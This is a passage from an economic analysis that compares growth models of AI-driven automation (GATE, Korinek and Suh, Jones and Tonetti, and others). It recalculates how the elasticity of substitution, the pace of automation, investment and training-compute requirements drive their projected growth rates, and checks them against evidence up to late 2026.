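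Korinek and Suh chose an automated share of 61 per cent to match labour's 66 per cent share of income, but the automated share needed for that match depends on σ. If the ratio of capital to output stays the same, it is 76 per cent at a σ of 0.3, 54 per cent at GATE's 0.61 and 43 per cent at 0.8. Changing σ in Korinek and Suh's model while keeping the 61 per cent therefore also changes labour's share of today's income.

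The 76 per cent is fairly close to the 81 per cent that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT for private business in 2023. But their figure covers tasks that machines do, while the shares in GATE and in Korinek and Suh cover tasks that machines could do. Nayebi's automatable share of 42 per cent comes from a World Economic Forum report. Unlike the others, it stays fixed while AI improves.

Because of these differences, automating another tenth of all tasks has different effects in different models. In GATE, going from 10 to 20 per cent removes a ninth of the work that only people can do, and raises the ceiling on output by about 21 per cent before ordinary capital grows. In Korinek and Suh's model, going from 61 to 71 per cent removes a quarter of that work and raises the ceiling by 80 per cent.

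## Which assumptions account for the differences in growth rates?

The models' main results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth above 30 per cent a year. Their values of σ differ only by about a factor of two, so σ alone is unlikely to explain that range.

| Model | σ | Automated share at the start | Automation path | Limit on machine input | Headline growth | Main driver |
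|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2021 report | No single value | Not used | AI replaces workers completely | Saving and natural resources | Above 30% a year judged possible this century | Full replacement of labour |
| *GATE* | 0.61 | 10% | 15 points per tenfold rise in compute, up to 100% | Chips, which cost more if bought quickly | 23% in 2027 | Investment in AI |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 0.5 | 61% | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Saving, which does not bind | 2% | Pace of automation and σ |
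| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 0.5 | 61% | All tasks within 5 or 20 years | Saving | 18% | Machine productivity and saving |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | Not used | Not used | AI can do all human work | Saving and the cost of an AI worker | 30% | Cheap AI workers |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, partial automation | 0.5 | Not specified | 90% of tasks, over about a decade | None | Output rises 100-fold | Share of tasks left to people |
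| Jones and Tonetti, past trend | 0.3 | 81% in 2023 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, rising | Investment of 20% of output | 2.5% by 2075 | Past pace of automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | 81% in 2023 | 4% of remaining tasks a year, rising | Investment of 20% of output | Nearly 10% in 2040 | Faster improvement of machines |
| Acemoglu | Barely matters | Not used | About 5% of tasks in ten years | Not modelled | At most 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year | Few tasks and modest savings |

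Moving one assumption at a time from one model to another gives a better idea of how much each one adds to the difference in growth rates. The figures below are new calculations from the models' published formulas, not results that the modellers report.

### Exchanging σ

If Korinek and Suh used GATE's σ of 0.61, growth under business as usual would rise from 2 to about 2.5 per cent a year. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 it would fall to 1.4 per cent. Growth under full automation would stay at 18 per cent in both cases, because σ does not appear in that formula. With the higher σ, however, saving would become the limit on growth once machines took over 7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, instead of 9.

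GATE's σ would make a bigger difference in Jones and Tonetti's model, where automation feeds back into research. In the calibration that continues past trends, Φ, the measure of increasing returns, would rise from about 1 to 1.6, well into the range where growth eventually explodes. But by their rule of thumb, income would still take more than 80 years to become infinite.

That exchange also makes the model fit history poorly. Halving the estimated pace of past automation would restore the fit but bring Φ back down to about 0.9.

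GATE would still produce fast growth with a lower σ. Suppose again that AI becomes able to do another 8 percentage points of tasks each year, that digital workers are plentiful and that people can change tasks. When the automated share is 30 per cent, growth is 21 per cent a year at the default σ, 16 per cent at Korinek and Suh's 0.5 and 11 per cent at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Even the lowest rate is more than four times the 2.5 per cent that Jones and Tonetti project for 2075 from past trends.

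### Exchanging the pace of automation

The rest of the gap comes mainly from how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. When workers can move between tasks and machines are plentiful, output grows at m/(1 − σ), where m is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Because m is measured relative to the remaining tasks, it does not depend on whether a model counts the work of tractors as automated tasks, so it is easier to compare across models than the automated share.

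| Pace of automation | m | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 | Growth at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% | 1.4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| American private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| American computer industry | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI, first year | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GATE at 50% automated, gaining 8 points a year | 16% | 23% | 32% | 41% |
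| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI, first year | 20% | 29% | 40% | 51% |

Growth rises by a factor of 1.8 across a row, from the lowest σ to the highest, and by a factor of 20 down a column, as automation gets faster. Growth is only about 4 per cent with GATE's σ and the past pace of automation in private business, but 23 per cent with Jones and Tonetti's σ and GATE's pace.

σ would matter more if its true value were outside the range these models use. It would also matter more if workers could not change tasks, because the same move from 0.3 to 0.61 would then multiply growth by 3.6.

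The lower rows show how fast the upper limit on output grows. An economy would need enough machines for its actual output to grow that fast.

### How long 20 per cent growth could last in GATE

Potlogea and Ho's most surprising result is that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. The total gain available by that point is modest, so the result does not show that partial automation is powerful.

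GATE starts with so much computing power that more chips would add almost nothing on the tasks AI can already do. The 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI could support over a trillion digital workers on the easiest tenth of tasks, compared with 3.6 billion human workers. Nearly all the gain must therefore come from automating more tasks.

Raising the automated share from 10 to 30 per cent increases the labour composite (the combined quantity of labour from people and AI) by a factor of at most 1.9 at the default σ, and by a factor of 1.35 at ρ = −5, the strictest setting. Output rises by the same factors once ordinary capital has caught up, and by less before that.

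A 1.9-fold rise can sustain 20 per cent growth for about three and a half years, and a 1.35-fold rise for less than two. If workers cannot change tasks, the composite rises by only 47 per cent at the default σ and 5 per cent at ρ = −5. Growth above 20 per cent at this stage therefore reflects the speed of automation, and it cannot last unless automation continues.

### The speed needed for 30 per cent growth

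The same formulas show how fast the non-automated share must shrink to produce explosive growth. The table covers growth of 30 per cent a year and the slightly faster case of 30 per cent compounded continuously.

| σ | 30% over a year, workers move | 30% over a year, workers stay | Continuous 30%, workers move | Continuous 30%, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 105% | 24% | 120% |
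| 0.3 | 18% | 61% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.61 | 10% | 17% | 12% | 20% |

The speeds in the table are continuous rates, so they can exceed 100 per cent. At a rate of 105 per cent, machines take over about two-thirds of the remaining tasks within a year.

With Jones and Tonetti's σ and mobile workers, automation would have to proceed at about 11 times its past pace in private business, or four to five times its past pace in the computer industry. With GATE's σ, 2.5 times the computer industry's pace would be enough in the long run. In GATE itself, automation has to be faster at first, about 16 per cent a year, because ordinary capital takes time to catch up.

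Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario reaches the speed required at σ = 0.5 by about the thirteenth year, but saving still limits its long-run growth to 18 per cent.

### When each assumption matters most

If some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow, the growth rate depends on both the pace of automation and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). Doubling the pace of automation doubles the growth rate, as does raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75.

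σ matters most if automation stops partway. With a tenth of tasks left to people and mobile workers, the ceiling on output is 27 times its original level at Jones and Tonetti's σ and about 345 times at GATE's. The lower ceiling allows about 12 years of 30 per cent growth and the higher one about 22. The pace at which automation reached that point affects how quickly output rises, but not how far.

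Whether workers can change tasks matters most when σ is low. For a given pace of automation, free movement between tasks makes growth 1/σ times as fast, which is five times at σ = 0.2 but only 1.25 times at σ = 0.8. Reallocation therefore matters at least as much as the choice between the models' values of σ. Workers' ability to change tasks also depends on how long they have to adjust, which is decades in Jones and Tonetti's projection from past trends but only five years in the aggressive AGI scenario.

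Once machines can do every task, σ and reallocation no longer affect growth, which then depends on how much the economy invests and how productive its machines are. Households in Korinek and Suh's model save 56 per cent of output. If they invested only the 20 per cent that Jones and Tonetti assume, with the model's other settings unchanged, a fully automated economy would not grow in the long run, because new machines would only replace those that wore out.

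Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 per cent growth from the same investment rate, partly because nothing wears out in their main case. Without wear, Korinek and Suh's economy would grow by 10 per cent a year. The remaining gap comes from differences in how much output each dollar of machinery produces, which for AI workers depends on the price of computing. Neither figure depends much on assumptions about tasks or σ, so a better estimate of σ could not settle which is more accurate.

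Jones and Tonetti's machines also keep improving, while Korinek and Suh's stay the same in the main simulations. This difference matters more the longer full automation lasts. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's economy starts far below Korinek and Suh's constant 18 per cent, but eventually exceeds it if every task can be automated.

### Growth and investment through late 2026

World output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year, and the fastest simulated growth paths already look hard to reconcile with that. The clearest case is GATE's default simulation, which has 23 per cent growth in 2027, although Epoch AI warns in the documentation that investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from actual investment.

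Korinek and Suh give no calendar dates, so the dates here are counted from March 2024, when their paper appeared. By December 2026, machines could do 82 per cent of tasks in the aggressive scenario, 66 per cent in the baseline AGI scenario and 62 per cent under business as usual. Even with no added machines, output per worker would have grown by an average of about 10 per cent a year in the aggressive scenario and 4 per cent in the baseline one. Both growth rates are lower bounds, since higher returns would also have encouraged more investment.

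The aggressive scenario is therefore much faster than the record so far, at least if firms start using machines for a task as soon as machines can do it. The baseline scenario is also too fast, but by much less, and a later start or a short delay in adoption could explain that.

Jones and Tonetti's projection from past trends fits recent growth better than their computer calibration, which starts too fast to describe the American economy of the early 2020s. This is weak evidence for the projection, because its growth rate rises by only half a percentage point between 2020 and 2075, and such a gradual change would look like steady growth in a few years of data.

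Actual AI investment has risen, as it does in GATE, but to a much lower level. *GATE* puts spending by the major AI firms at about $200 billion in 2024, and the model's planner raises AI investment 125-fold, to $25 trillion, in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 list of the organisation's findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

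If the whole industry quadrupled its spending every year, spending would rise 125-fold in about three and a half years. Few industries have grown that fast, and AI spending would eventually be limited by how much the world saves. Still, actual investment is growing quickly enough that GATE's projections for later years may be more informative than those for its first years.

We can test this by replacing the planner's investment with the recent growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Combined with GATE's assumption that software improves by 70 per cent a year, this makes effective compute grow about 4.4-fold a year. If the largest training run grows at the same rate, new tasks start to become automatable in the second half of 2028, and AI can do every task by late 2037. Between those dates, the automated share rises by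 nearly 10 percentage points a year, slightly more than the 8 points in the earlier examples.

On that path, growth would still be ordinary in late 2026. Once new tasks became automatable, the ceiling on output would start to rise by almost 20 per cent a year, although digital workers would at first be scarce on the newest tasks. GATE's forecast for 2027 therefore results mostly from its investment assumption, while fast growth later depends on the link between compute and automation. When Epoch AI launched the model, it expected the gains to arrive over roughly a decade, which is close to this slower path.

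This calculation uses one year of capacity data. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6, because newer systems have better memory and faster connections between chips. In GATE, that would make digital workers cheaper but would not by itself make new tasks automatable.

### What AI can do and what firms have automated

*GATE* and Korinek and Suh's model count the tasks that machines could do and assume that the economy automates them as soon as doing so is profitable. Slow output growth is therefore evidence against the combination of rapidly improving AI and immediate adoption, but it cannot show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

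Direct tests of AI's abilities also need careful interpretation. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on its capabilities index. None met the organisation's standard for an employee. This is evidence against full automation of this kind of office work in November 2026, but it is little help in estimating the share of tasks automated. An AI system could do most of the small tasks in a job and still fail as an employee because it does a few of them badly.

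Use of AI is a different measure. Epoch AI also found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A researcher who uses a model to edit a paper or write some code has not automated the research. Actual use may be higher, because authors do not always report it.

Slow adoption would make σ important again, even if AI could already do every task. Suppose firms handed over only a tenth of the remaining human tasks each year. People would still limit output, as they do under business as usual. With mobile workers and plentiful machines, output would grow by about 16 per cent a year at Jones and Tonetti's σ, 23 per cent at Korinek and Suh's and 31 per cent at GATE's.

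Korinek and Suh base their AGI scenarios on Hinton's 2023 guess, which runs from 2028 to 2043. The early end is less than two years away, and GATE's formula gives a date of late 2037, in the second half of the range. But AI that matched human experts in 2028 would produce the aggressive scenario's growth only if firms adopted it almost at once and it could also do physical work.

### Is 10^36.5 FLOP still a reasonable requirement?

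GATE's dates depend heavily on the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. The default of 10^36.5 FLOP comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the requirement from biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain. Epoch AI's documentation still uses it. Cotra also estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, so the default assumes that training this AI takes about three trillion times as much computation as a person needs to grow up and learn a job.

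GATE's range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP covers very different futures. The table assumes that effective compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year from the start of 2025 and that, as in GATE, longer running time can make up for a smaller training run. The last column shows the physical computation the final training run would need if software had improved by GATE's maximum factor of 10,000.

| Requirement for full automation | New tasks become automatable | AI can do all tasks | Physical computation in the final training run |
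|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | Early 2026 | Mid-2032 | 10^26.5 FLOP |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | Second half of 2028 | Late 2037 | 10^30 FLOP |
| 10^41 FLOP | Late 2031 | Late 2044 | 10^34.5 FLOP |

The later dates are probably too early for these requirements, because in GATE progress in software and hardware slows as it approaches its limits.

Very large training runs may also be impossible. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely limit training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Even after all the software gains, meeting the default requirement takes a run of about 10^30 FLOP, which is inside that range. Meeting the highest requirement, 10^41 FLOP, would take a run thousands of times larger than the top of the range. If that requirement were correct, scaling up current methods alone might never lead to full automation.

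Recent evidence suggests that the requirement is lower, at least for computer work. On the 4.4-fold path, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would be about 10^27 effective FLOP, less than a tenth of what GATE requires before AI can do any new tasks, so the automated share would be unchanged since the start of 2025. This is hard to believe because Claude Opus 4.5 had already beaten every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. *GATE* also cites evidence that AI systems could do tasks their predecessors could not.

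Progress on coding shows that automation has started sooner than the default allows. One way to remove this conflict is to lower the requirement to 10^33 FLOP, in which case new tasks would have become automatable in early 2026. A wider FLOP gap would also make automation start earlier, without changing the date at which AI could do everything. Progress on coding is much weaker evidence about the hardest tasks.

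The default figure for training compute now looks too high for most work on a computer. Physical work is the main reason not to lower it for all tasks, because such work may need robots and data from real-world practice, which more training compute does not supply. A single number for training compute probably leaves out the inputs that matter most for physical work.
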